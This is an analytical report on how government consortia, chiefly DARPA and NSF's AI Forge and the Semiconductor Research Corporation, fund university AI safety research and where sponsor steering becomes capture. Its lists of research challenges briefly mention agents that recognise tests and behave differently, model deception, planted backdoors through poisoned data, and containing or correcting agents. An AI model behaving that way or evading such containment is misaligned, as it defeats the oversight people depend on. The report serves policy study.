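# Government consortia that fund academic AI safety research: how they steer it and what protects its independence

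## How a research consortium works, and where steering can become capture

A research consortium is a group of sponsors, universities and sometimes companies that agree to fund or carry out a shared research programme. Governments have long used consortia in fields such as semiconductors. The United States, Britain and Canada now use them for AI safety, the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, understand why they act as they do and keep them under human control. In one current example, AI Forge, American defence agencies and AI companies work with universities on national security problems.

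Research sponsors have some say in the work they fund. They steer it when they choose the questions, and few people object to this when the money is public and the purpose is known. Steering becomes capture when a sponsor influences the answers or decides which ones are published. The two are hard to tell apart because the same officials can use the same powers to do either.

### Why governments pay universities

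An official who has to decide whether to buy, restrict or approve an AI system needs an assessment of how it behaves. The company that built it knows most about it but also profits from a favourable assessment. Academics can give a second opinion, provided they have access to the system and neither the company nor the official can punish them for an unwelcome finding. Capture therefore hurts the sponsor too, because a government that controls the findings is paying for research that only repeats its own view.

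Companies also leave gaps in research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, argues in its guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), that industry underfunds work on the problems of military systems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". These systems have to work where lives depend on them, connect to old equipment and meet strict certification rules. The programme covers interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attack). AI companies study all of these themselves, but DARPA says they neglect the military versions. There is also little money in finding out that a product is worse than its maker claims or that a ministry should not use it at all, and a government sponsor may be no keener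 on that research than a company is.

Universities also train people. DARPA wants AI Forge to help universities, companies and government exchange talent, and a student who has spent years on a safety problem may later evaluate systems for a regulator. This training is useful even when a project finds nothing. But a student who hopes to work for a sponsor has a reason not to embarrass it.

### From the sponsor's budget to the student

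A consortium has a central hub that issues calls for proposals, makes the awards and collects the results. The hub may be a government office, a charity or a contractor, and a different body may choose which proposals to fund. Sponsors contribute money, staff time, computing or access to AI models, and universities employ the researchers.

AI Forge's sponsors include DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of general science. NSF (2026) announced that a nonprofit would administer the programme's forum. Riverside Research does this work, according to *About AI Forge*, the public site of GovSignals, the company that operates the online platform. Riverside publishes the call and collects proposals, a governing council chooses among them, and Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The university may spend the money on salaries, students'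 stipends and tuition, travel, and indirect costs (buildings and administration). If indirect costs were charged at an illustrative 50 per cent of direct costs, they would take 33 cents of each dollar reaching the university. The other 67 cents would pay for the project, including doctoral students' stipends and tuition.

By then the sponsor, the hub and the university have each attached conditions, and the student may have read none of them. The length of the award matters more to the student than the overhead does. An AI Forge award lasts twelve months and an American doctorate usually takes about five years, so a student who depends on this money needs several awards in a row.

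### How much control each type of award gives

American law classifies federal awards by their purpose and by how involved the agency expects to be. The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) defines the first three types below. The fourth, the subaward, is the usual way for a hub to pay a university.

| Type of award | Purpose | The funder's part during the work |
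|---|---|---|
| Grant | To support a public purpose that a law authorises | The agency expects no substantial involvement |
| Cooperative agreement | Same as a grant | The agency expects substantial involvement |
| Procurement contract | To acquire property or services for the government's own benefit or use | The agency is a customer and specifies what it is buying |
| Subaward | To pass part of an award on to another organisation | The hub supervises, and passes down the sponsor's terms along with its own |

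A Colorado State University table lists the sponsor's involvement in the scope of work as "none" for a grant, "little to substantial" for a cooperative agreement and "substantial" for a contract. For grants, "none" is accurate only once the work has begun, because an agency that only makes grants still writes the call for proposals and chooses which ones to fund.

A cooperative agreement suits AI safety well, because officials often hold the data or test facilities that researchers need. But it also means an official is involved when the results start to look bad. Under a contract, the government can refuse work that doesn't meet its specification, which is reasonable for software but dangerous when the work is a research finding. The types of agreement are also less distinct than the table suggests, because the statute lets an agency use a contract whenever it decides in a specific instance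 that one is appropriate. Under a subaward, the university's agreement is with the hub, so a researcher with a complaint about the sponsor must first take it to an organisation that depends on the sponsor's money.

### A test for capture

Steering is a funder's influence on which questions researchers study. Capture is a funder's influence on which answers they reach, publish or get rewarded for, or on whether anyone may question the funder's own assumptions. The definition of capture includes those assumptions because the choice of questions can settle the answers in advance. For example, a programme that funds only ways to make a system safer will not find that the system should stay switched off.

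An outsider can test for capture by asking whether a project could reach a result that embarrasses a sponsor, publish it, and have its researchers funded again. All three must be possible, because if a team publishes freely but never receives another award, other teams learn to avoid such results.

One can apply the test to a consortium's rules by checking who can stop a project or a paper, on what grounds, by what deadline, and whether anybody outside would know. One can also apply it to the consortium's record by looking for embarrassing results and finding out what happened to the people who produced them.

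A programme's record of grants and results is hard to interpret, especially when the programme is new. If one application in five succeeds and decisions are independent and fair, there is still a 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, chance that five critics of a sponsor will all fail at their next attempt. Five refusals are therefore weak evidence of retaliation. The probability drops below 5 per cent only at fourteen refusals, and a young programme is unlikely to have fourteen openly critical projects. An absence of embarrassing results is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the sponsor's systems work well or that researchers avoided work they guessed would be unwelcome. Judgements about a new programme's independence therefore have to rest mostly on its rules.

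### Seven points of influence

A funder can influence research when it writes the questions, decides who may apply, chooses projects, sets contract terms, grants access to models and computing, reviews outputs, and renews or ends awards.

A consortium steers research most directly by writing the questions. DARPA, for example, wants AI Forge applicants to design sandboxes (closed software environments for AI agents) that guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness". The wording favours the convenient answer, that containment need not make agents less effective. But DARPA's background note to the question allows for trade-offs between security and performance, so a team that found a severe trade-off would still have properly answered the question. Steering would become capture if DARPA accepted only proposals that assumed such a sandbox is possible.

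Rules on who may apply can exclude good researchers for defensible reasons. A defence sponsor may allow only citizens and permanent residents to lead projects on security grounds, as AI Forge does, and lose some talent as a result. That restriction does not depend on what applicants are likely to find. If a sponsor instead required each applicant to provide a letter of support from the company whose model they wanted to test, the rule would look like a check on feasibility, but the company could use it to exclude its critics before anyone had read their proposals.

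Funders choose projects in two main ways. One is merit review, in which outside experts assess proposals against published criteria. NSF has two criteria, intellectual merit (advancing knowledge) and broader impacts (benefiting society). The National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, surveyed the agency's staff and found that 96 per cent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53 per cent thought so of broader impacts. Officials have most room to apply their own preferences under the vaguer criterion, though 61 per cent of staff also reported giving it less weight. NSF has also reduced the role of outside experts. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that NSF used to require at least three external reviewers for most grants, but in December 2025 lowered the minimum to two reviewers, of whom in some cases only one must be external. NSF said,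 in a notice carried by the University of Utah, that its programme officers generally know enough to recommend a decision without the usual three reviews.

The other way is to trust a programme manager, an official with personal authority to choose, redirect and stop projects. DARPA's managers may consult reviewers but don't have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), although the agency's leadership must agree to support or end a project. This discretion can help independent research, because one convinced official can back an unorthodox idea that a panel's average score would rule out. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, a study of the US energy department's counterpart to DARPA, found that programme directors there tended to fund proposals on which the experts disagreed more, and seemed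 to prefer those that reviewers called creative. The study concerned energy technology, however, and officials who are willing to back unorthodox ideas may not be willing to back research that is awkward for the funder.

A manager who picks a project that divided the reviewers, because it fills a gap in the programme, is steering, while an official who rejects a well-reviewed project because its likely finding would contradict government policy is engaging in capture. A rule proposed in May 2026 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, would make capture easier. Senior appointees would check applications as part of merit review, and discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*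 (2026). An appointee could use this power to favour one topic over another, which is steering, or to refuse a project because of its expected findings, which is capture, and the quoted phrase doesn't distinguish between the two. Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). But NSF has proposed a similar rule, and more than 100 organisations have complained about it in a letter to Congress, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

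Contract terms get less attention than selection but can do as much damage. Requiring a permissive open-source licence is a form of steering that helps other researchers check the work. But a contract that lets the sponsor block any paper without giving reasons can lead to capture before the project starts, because the researchers know about the clause when they decide what to look for.

Access to models and computing is a form of support, and a sponsor can reasonably ration it by what each proposal needs. It would be capture if, for example, a company lent its model to a consortium and then withdrew it from the one team that had reported a dangerous flaw. The team would still have its grant but could no longer run its experiment. This influence is easy to overlook in a consortium's paperwork, because a government sponsor's promise to respect academic freedom does not by itself bind a company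 that sets its own terms of use.

Sponsors have good reasons to read results before publication, since a draft may contain secret information or working instructions for attacking a system in use. A clause that allows a thirty-day check for such material is steering at most. The same clause allows capture when an official uses it to hold a paper until a purchase has gone through, or to press researchers to soften a conclusion. Preventing this depends largely on whether the clause includes a closed list of grounds, a deadline, and a right to publish once the deadline has passed.

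The funder then decides whether to renew or end the award. It is ordinary management to stop a project that has missed its milestones, but the crudest form of capture to stop one for publishing a criticism. US agencies may already end an award that no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that the second Trump administration has terminated awards worth billions of dollars, often on the ground that they did not fit its policies. The proposed rule would extend the power to any case in which termination is "in the interest of" the agency. It would give the same power to any "pass-through entity", an organisation that hands federal money on to others, as many hubs do. An agency that changes its priorities and drops a whole topic is steering, even if doing so is wasteful. But with grounds this broad, a researcher who lost an award after an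 unwelcome paper would struggle to prove that the paper was the reason.

### Two older rules and their limits

Governments faced these problems long before they funded AI safety research. Britain has a rule about who should receive research money, and the United States has one about who may publish.

The British rule is the Haldane principle, named after Viscount Haldane, who wrote a 1918 report on the machinery of government. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, "such as a peer review process". A minister must "have regard to" the principle when making grants to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), setting the terms of those grants, or giving directions to UKRI, which contains Britain's research councils.

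Each part of that wording narrows the protection. A minister who must "have regard to" a principle has to consider it but may still decide against it. The principle covers only individual proposals, so a minister can favour a whole field or withhold money from one without breaching it. Peer review is included only as an example of a suitable evaluation. The duty applies only to the functions of the research councils, so it excludes money that a government department spends through a body of its own, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The section also doesn't cover publication.

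The American rule dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology through universities, but a National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that open scientific communication contributed little to the loss, and the directive largely favored openness. It applies to federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over such work, the agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before making the award. An agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

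This is a strong rule for a consortium because it takes away the sponsor's most convenient option, which is to leave a project officially open while quietly holding back the awkward parts. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* criticized the closing exception early on as a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The definition is also weak because it depends on whether researchers in a field ordinarily publish their results, so if a university accepts a contract with publication limits, its project may no longer count as fundamental research. Agencies may also classify the work later, since the directive tells them to review their awards periodically.

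Pentagon officials have had to remind the military services and defence agencies to comply with the policy on fundamental research. Restrictions on unclassified research multiplied after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2008 John J. Young Jr., the under secretary for acquisition, told the services and agencies to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. A later under secretary, Ashton Carter, sent a nearly identical memo, and the Federation said it was unclear what had prompted it.

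The directive covers only restrictions on research the government is funding. A sponsor can comply fully, let an embarrassing paper be published on time, and then reject the researchers' next proposal.

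## AI Forge: defence agencies, AI companies and American universities

AI Forge pays university teams for a year's work on AI safety problems that matter to the American military and intelligence agencies. DARPA and NSF developed the programme together and work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which tests AI models for the government and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the new abbreviation, CAISSI.

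DARPA published the first set of research questions in June 2026. No award had appeared on the programme's public site by late November, so outsiders can judge the programme only by its rules, and the sponsors have not published all of them.

### From the AI Action Plan to the universities

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The plan calls for "a technology development program led by DARPA", in collaboration with US CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA quotes this line in its guide for applicants. The White House therefore chose the lead agency and the three fields, and left the agencies to find questions within those fields.

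They were sensible fields to choose, and many academics would have listed similar ones. A month before the plan appeared, Kraprayoon (2025) argued in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that business and government needed confidence in AI tools before they could benefit from them. Kraprayoon called for research on how to understand and evaluate unexpected AI behaviour, secure the hardware and prepare for a world with many AI agents (systems that plan and take actions on their own).

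The choice of DARPA as leader matters more, because DARPA is a mission agency, which funds research to serve its own department's task, while NSF funds science in general. NSF now presents itself as a joint developer of AI Forge, a larger role than the plan gave it. But the programme manager, Matthew Marge, works for DARPA, and NSF directs people to DARPA's website for more information. When NSF announced the programme, Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official responsible for technology and partnerships, welcomed "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community". The published selection steps do not include NSF's merit review.

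GovSignals, which operates the platform, lists thirteen government sponsors. Eleven are defence or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA (the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA). The other two are NSF and US CAISI.

On 8 October 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement with NSF to coordinate research and put AI Forge's funding at $40 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*. The announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, does not give the period the money covers or each agency's share. At the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million a project, $40 million would pay for 26 projects if none of it were spent on administration or computing. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, so the money could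 last about four years.

Universities became involved on 1 June 2026, when DARPA (2026) published a request for information, a questionnaire that agencies use before they ask for proposals. DARPA received nearly 130 responses before the request closed three weeks later, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, from Harvard and MIT to the military academy at West Point. Almost every university that replied therefore appears to have joined.

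### Who wrote the questions

Applicants must propose work on one of the "critical AI challenges" in DARPA's guide. DARPA says the challenges draw on a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) agreed on the challenges there with chief AI officers from over fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and other government stakeholders. DARPA also talked to the people who wrote the AI Action Plan.

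DARPA has not named the eight companies, and neither DARPA nor NSF mentions any academics at the workshop. Both agencies describe the list as a synthesis of what experts in industry and government think. Some academics may have attended as advisers, and officials at both agencies often come from universities, but universities had no acknowledged part in choosing the questions. DARPA published its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), on the same day as the finished list came out. In the request, DARPA asked each university to rank the three fields by its own interest and explain the ranking, but did not ask whether the challenges were the right ones.

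The sponsors argue that this arrangement keeps the research relevant. Officials know where AI systems fail in use, and companies know what they have already tried, much of it unpublished. An academic working alone can spend years on a problem that a company has already solved. In DARPA's launch statement, Marge argues that companies have the models and computing, universities have the depth and the students, and some research needs both. This is a good argument for having companies and officials in the room, but it doesn't explain why academics were missing. Including a dozen of them would have cost little, and they would have been the only people there who neither bought nor sold AI systems.

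DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", meaning the tests and tools a buyer uses to check that a system works as claimed. It is therefore offering to let companies help design the checks on their own products. Their help is needed in practice, because a test that examines the inside of a model is useless unless the company provides access. But a company also benefits from a test that its model is likely to pass, and eight rivals could easily agree to leave out a weakness they all share.

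DARPA describes the work as pre-competitive, meaning that rival companies are willing to share the results. They will share a better method for detecting poisoned training data, for example, but are much less likely to welcome a finding that one firm's model is far easier to hijack than another's, even though a defence official choosing between the two would badly want to know.

### What the challenges ask for

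The June list has fifteen challenges, five in each of three fields. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second list of nine challenges in four fields.

| Field | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour; trace failures that follow long chains of events; automate explanations; make agents' decisions traceable; evaluate AI systems that do science | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
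| Control | Build models that know when to ask for help; record where every component came from; contain agents in sandboxes; correct agents while they run; design tests that predict performance in use | Keep agents within authorised bounds; verify that they stay steerable as aims and conditions change; control AI systems that do research on their own |
| Adversarial robustness | Resist poisoned training data; defend against attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents; secure systems that keep learning; develop credible benchmarks | Withstand attackers who adapt; keep AI secure and available after a compromise |
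| Assurance | Not a separate field | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; justify continued trust in a system as conditions change |

Much of this would be familiar to an AI safety researcher who had never worked for the military. DARPA traces many failures to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. It worries that agents may recognise a test and behave differently, and wants evaluators to probe for deception. A team that already studies these problems for civilian reasons could apply without changing its research much.

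The two challenges on testing leave the most room for embarrassing results. DARPA wants evaluations that estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures as well as average performance, and benchmarks credible enough to support decisions about certification and deployment. A successful team might show that a system the Army had already bought was unfit for use. DARPA's request for tests that could produce such a finding counts in the programme's favour.

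None of the fifteen challenges is about whether an AI system should do a particular military task. DARPA could reply that it develops technology, and that commanders, lawyers and Congress decide how to use it. That division of labour is fair as long as those decision-makers also get evidence about the tasks for which control does not work well enough.

All fifteen June questions are about how to do something, which assumes that it can be done. The questions at the top of the second list begin with "Can we", so a researcher could answer no. One is whether people can maintain effective authority over agents as objectives change. But the nine headings below them are still instructions, such as "Enforce Authorized Bounds", so it is unclear whether a team that expected to answer no would win an award.

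DARPA plans to update the list every six months because AI research changes quickly, and a list from 2026 would look dated well before the end of an ordinary five-year grant. This schedule disadvantages people who need longer than six months to build up expertise. Protecting groups of agents was a separate challenge in June but has no heading of its own on the second list. GovSignals tells unsuccessful universities that they may submit revised ideas later if they fit the challenges published for that cycle. A doctoral student who had just started on multi-agent defence would have to hope that the topic fitted under another heading.

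### A contested question settled in advance

In one of the June challenges, DARPA not only presumes that a solution exists but also takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Most AI models stop learning when their training ends, and developers update them by training them again on newer data. A system with continual learning keeps changing while people use it. DARPA wants such systems because retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. It also recognises that an enemy who can influence the incoming data can gradually corrupt the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and it asks researchers to solve these security problems.

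Whether the benefits outweigh the risks is an empirical question, and the answer must depend on the system. A filter for malicious email has to keep up with its attackers, and it can make an occasional mistake without much harm. If an enemy spent a month feeding misleading data to a system that helps identify targets, the system could get the wrong people killed. DARPA does not estimate the benefits or the risks, and it makes no exception for any type of system.

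Continual learning also makes some of DARPA's other aims harder to reach. In the challenge on recording where components came from, DARPA wants officials to be able to see exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version. If a proper test takes a day, officials can test every version of a model that developers retrain once a month, but only one in twenty-four versions of a model that updates itself every hour, and that version is replaced before the test ends.

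A team could accept DARPA's position and still do honest work. It might find that none of its defences held, or include a model retrained every night as a comparison. It would have more trouble proposing that comparison as the whole project, to find out where the military should do without continual learning. The people choosing projects could reasonably reject it for failing to address the challenge, and the finding would then never be produced. This is the clearest case in the June list of a sponsor protecting its own assumption from being questioned, which is a form of capture even though no official interferes with any result.

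DARPA's approach has some merit. Armed forces decide which capabilities they need, and a funder can't reopen each of those decisions in every call. DARPA also stated its position publicly, where it is open to criticism, which is much better than leaving reviewers to apply it silently. This is only one of fifteen challenges, and a sceptic may find money elsewhere. But DARPA would have lost nothing by asking under what conditions continual learning is safe enough to use. Enthusiasts and sceptics could both have applied, and the military would have learned where to use it.

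The second list has no heading for continual learning. DARPA may have dropped the position or moved the topic into a broader challenge on recovering from attacks.

### How a proposal becomes a project

Riverside Research, the hub, and the Governing Council share the work of selection. The steps, as GovSignals sets them out, are these:

1. A university joins the forum, the programme's membership body. It need not already hold a federal contract, according to GovSignals.
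2. Riverside sends the call to members. Each university may reply with one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. Riverside passes the abstracts to the Council, which decides which teams go forward.
4. Those teams present their projects at a Pitch Day, in person or by video.
5. The Council chooses the winners and gives Riverside their names.
6. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
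7. The team works for twelve months and demonstrates its results to the Council.

Because each university may submit only one abstract, much of the selection happens before Riverside sees anything. If a large university has eight groups that want to apply, seven drop out at this stage. University administrators probably decide which ones, because every application needs a letter of endorsement from the university. The request for information worked in a similar way. The research office at the University of Colorado Boulder gathered statements of up to 250 words from researchers, set a deadline six days before DARPA's and did not promise to include every contribution, according to its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*.

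An administrator who can submit only one proposal has an obvious reason to pick the one the sponsors seem most likely to want. It would be risky to choose a project meant to show that a favoured military technology does not work. Such a project could be dropped without any sponsor discouraging it, and it would not appear in any record of refused proposals.

The limit does make a fast decision possible, since the Council would have at most 645 pages of abstracts to read if all 129 institutions applied. It also stops a few big computer science departments from crowding out everyone else. Researchers whose own university doesn't select their project can still join any number of other universities' teams without using up their own university's slot. Someone with an awkward idea therefore needs only one of the 129 universities to support it, though they would still have to find a colleague there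 to lead the project.

The Council then decides twice, first on the abstracts and again after Pitch Day. Its membership is not public. GovSignals mentions a technical review and lists technical evaluation among the functions of the platform's "government workspace", which suggests that officials carry out the review or at least supervise it. The published steps do not provide for independent academic reviewers.

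Company representatives may have a say too. DARPA describes the forum as a body of industry, university and government participants that will "identify, fund, and manage" the research. If companies have seats on the Council, one of them could vote on a proposal to attack its own model. A rule that members must leave the room when they have a stake in a proposal would prevent this. If companies don't have seats, the agencies that set the challenges probably choose the projects by themselves. Having a few outside academics on the Council would reduce the agencies' control. The sponsors have not said whether the Council has such a rule or any outside academics.

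The same department runs an older programme that does use expert reviewers, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). The research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force choose subject areas and ask for proposals. In the 2026 round, experts screened 451 short white papers, asked for 74 full proposals and selected 20 teams, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. The department steers this research much as AI Forge's sponsors steer theirs, by deciding which subjects are strategically important. But applicants at least know that people with relevant expertise compared the proposals on merit.

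Unlike written review, a Pitch Day lets the Council ask a question and hear the answer at once, and it spares teams months of work on a long document that will probably fail. But the Council may reward confidence. A researcher who promises secure agents in twelve months will make a better pitch than one who promises to find out whether secure agents are possible. Written reviews also leave reasons on file, which a rejected team could use to argue that the Council had treated it unfairly. Riverside notifies the losing teams, but the published steps do not include giving them reasons.

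### Twelve months at a time

MURI and AI Forge awards both pay about $1.5 million a year, but MURI awards last longer. A MURI award averages $7.5 million over five years, while awards in AI Forge's first cycle are limited to $1.5 million. Funding for the full five years depends on the MURI team's progress and on Congress continuing to provide the money.

A current MURI project on reliable AI illustrates the difference. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes an attempt by five universities to combine machine learning with logical rules. The University of Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million over five years, slightly less than an AI Forge team can spend in one year. The Maryland group has time to start with mathematical theory and leave the software until later, whereas an AI Forge team must have something to demonstrate after twelve months.

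One-year awards suit some of the challenges well. A team can build a test for agents, run it on current models and report the results while those models are still in use, which helps officials far more than a perfect answer years later. Short awards also let the sponsors try a risky idea and stop if it fails. A year seems too short for research on what happens inside a model, because researchers may need that long just to discover that their first approach was wrong.

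Short awards also give the Council more influence over people it has already funded. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months. The deadline for the first was 24 August 2026, according to Granted AI, a commercial grant listing. Three months later, the public site still showed no awards. If selection takes at least three months, a team that wants to avoid a funding gap must apply again by its ninth month. It would be asking the Council for more money before demonstrating the results of its first project, and perhaps while deciding how bluntly to write them up. It would also need to win its university's single slot again.

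DARPA also wants contracts signed quickly. Its request for information asked whether a university had ever signed a subcontract containing government clauses within 30 calendar days of selection. It asked universities that had not to say which terms usually delayed them, and gave intellectual property rights and publication restrictions as examples. University lawyers most need time to read these terms, since a researcher's right to publish may depend on one sentence in a long document. The question doesn't show that AI Forge restricts publication, and DARPA may have asked it so that it could remove clauses universities would refuse. But a university that says it has signed within 30 days has less room to argue over a bad clause.

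### Money, people and code

In June DARPA announced projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", but the limit for the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overhead. If overhead came to 50 per cent of direct costs, a university would have $1 million for the research itself. At an illustrative $100,000 a person, that pays for about ten people. The university has to find them quickly and may be unable to keep them after a year. The lead investigator must spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the project throughout.

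Large established groups can manage this more easily than a young academic with two students. Groups with defence connections may have a further advantage. In its questionnaire, DARPA asked about partnerships with military contractors and technology that the military had already adopted, though it was gathering information, not scoring applications. The eligibility rules partly offset any such advantage, because GovSignals excludes national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres, which are university laboratories with long-term defence contracts. The money will therefore go to ordinary academic departments and military academies, whose staff mostly have other sources of income and can more easily risk annoying a sponsor.

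The rule that only citizens and permanent residents may lead a project also covers its co-leaders. In June DARPA expected to apply it to all key research staff, but GovSignals now says that a researcher on an H-1B visa, a temporary work permit for skilled foreigners, may be a team's technical lead. Each foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before joining the pitch phase. Only the leader or a co-leader may present at Pitch Day, so a colleague may have to present for the person who knows the work best.

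The sponsors' reason is security. In January 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered new protections against foreign influence and theft in a memorandum on fundamental research, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Officials have some reason for caution when a project involves attacks on systems the military uses. But the limit on leaders seems to add little, because the sponsors already check every foreign participant and expect teams to release their code publicly.

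GovSignals says projects should use a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0. Such a licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying or publishing their improvements. This helps other researchers check results and lets the companies put publicly funded work directly into their products. DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property.

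An open licence governs what other people may do with code once a team has released it. It doesn't, however, give the team a right to publish a paper, nor does it set a deadline for the sponsor's review. A project could still comply if it published a useful tool but left out the table showing how often the tool failed.

### What the companies can see and supply

The sponsors provide computing on top of the $1.5 million. Teams estimate and justify how much they need, and no project has a fixed limit. The computing could be the most valuable part of an award, because few university departments can pay for experiments on the largest models. It also makes the team dependent on whoever supplies it.

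In the first cycle, support comes as cloud computing or "model credits". With cloud computing, a team can run a model with published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and examine everything inside it. With credits for a company's own model, a team can usually send questions and read answers but can't see the internal workings. Three weeks of such questions may be enough to show that a model is unsafe, but they won't show which internal mechanism is responsible, which is what DARPA asks for in its first interpretability challenge. The company may also be able to see what the team is testing during the work.

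Whether this threatens a project depends on the company's terms. Many adversarial experiments involve getting a model to do what its maker forbids, so a supplier that enforced its usual customer rules could shut down research DARPA had paid for. An agreement that exempted AI Forge teams from those rules and promised them access until the end of their project would solve most of the problem. The sponsors have not published such an agreement or named the suppliers.

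The companies may also read what universities told DARPA in June. By responding, each university agreed that DARPA could share its submission with federal employees and outside advisers, including national security representatives of frontier AI companies once those companies had joined the forum. The submissions name key faculty and describe their research, facilities and interests. Sharing them has a reasonable purpose, since a company's engineers can spot work that duplicates their own and suggest where their models would help. DARPA warned universities to leave out confidential business information they had no authority to share.

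Still, a company that read nearly 130 of these documents would have an unusually good overview of the field, which it could use to recruit. DARPA promotes access to university talent as a benefit of joining. The company could also learn which academics planned to test its products. The public has no right to see the submissions, so the companies would know more about the universities' plans than the taxpayers who fund them. GovSignals does not say whether company representatives also read the abstracts, which contain actual research ideas and would be much more sensitive.

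### What the sponsors have not published

The most important missing document is the opportunity notice, which contains the formal rules for applicants. Riverside sends the call to forum members, and the notice is not on the public site. GovSignals publishes answers to applicants' questions, but some of them only refer back to the notice. When somebody asked whether universities had to contribute their own money, the answer referred them to section 8.7, which covers the evaluation criteria for awards. This may mean that a university improves its chances by paying part of the cost, which would favour rich universities, but confirming it would require the notice.

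Publication terms are missing too. DARPA describes the work as fundamental research, and GovSignals tells applicants to enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level on the form for foreign visitors. This is encouraging, because that status would bring the work under the protection of Directive 189, the 1985 policy on open research. But universities must also meet basic security standards for Federal Contract Information, which is government contract material not meant for public release. A project can easily involve both, for example when an official gives a team a private description of a military network and the team publishes a general method for defending it. The subcontract has to specify which material falls into each category and who settles disagreements about it.

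The first cycle has closed, and GovSignals lists no active projects or published outcomes. It had promised a schedule for the next cycle on 23 October 2026, but in late November it was still telling visitors to expect the schedule on that date. The delay may be trivial, since forum members may have received a schedule that the company forgot to post. But people outside the forum cannot tell whether the Council has chosen its first teams or which proposals it turned down.

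AI Forge does not need this secrecy to move quickly. On 4 June 2024 DARPA published the full call for another AI programme on the government's public grants website, with a reference number and a list of deadlines. Proposals were due ten weeks later, on 13 August, according to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024). The sponsors of AI Forge could publish their notice, a model subcontract and the names of the Council's members in the same way without delaying any awards.

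## The Semiconductor Research Corporation: companies and DARPA share a university programme

When DARPA launched AI Forge, it had been funding university research jointly with companies for 28 years. Its partner is the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit that American chip companies created in 1982. The two now fund seven university centres, and an applicant could learn far more about how proposals are selected from their published call than from AI Forge's public site. But chip companies pay for this research because they hope to use the results in their products. AI safety research may give companies reasons not to sell a product, which limits how much of SRC's design a safety consortium can copy.

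### Why rival companies shared research

Robert Noyce of Intel started SRC with several others, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Semiconductor Research Corporation*. American chip companies had been losing market share for years. Although they competed fiercely, they began to share some research costs and expertise in the 1980s, according to the National Research Council, which advises the US government. SRC would pay universities to do work that no company would fund by itself.

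The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Request for Information on How To Structure Proposed New Program* (2011) is the fullest account of the arrangement. SRC sent it to NIST when the agency was planning consortia for manufacturing research. Pre-competitive research, as SRC practises it, gives all members a common technology that each can use to develop its own products. For example, members might jointly fund a better way to remove heat from a stack of chips, and each would then design its own chip around the method. A project would not qualify if its results were valuable only to a company that kept them from the others.

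In practice, large companies decide what the industry needs. SRC once had a membership category for small businesses but dropped it, partly because the small businesses' objectives did not fit those of the larger members.

### DARPA's money and a longer horizon

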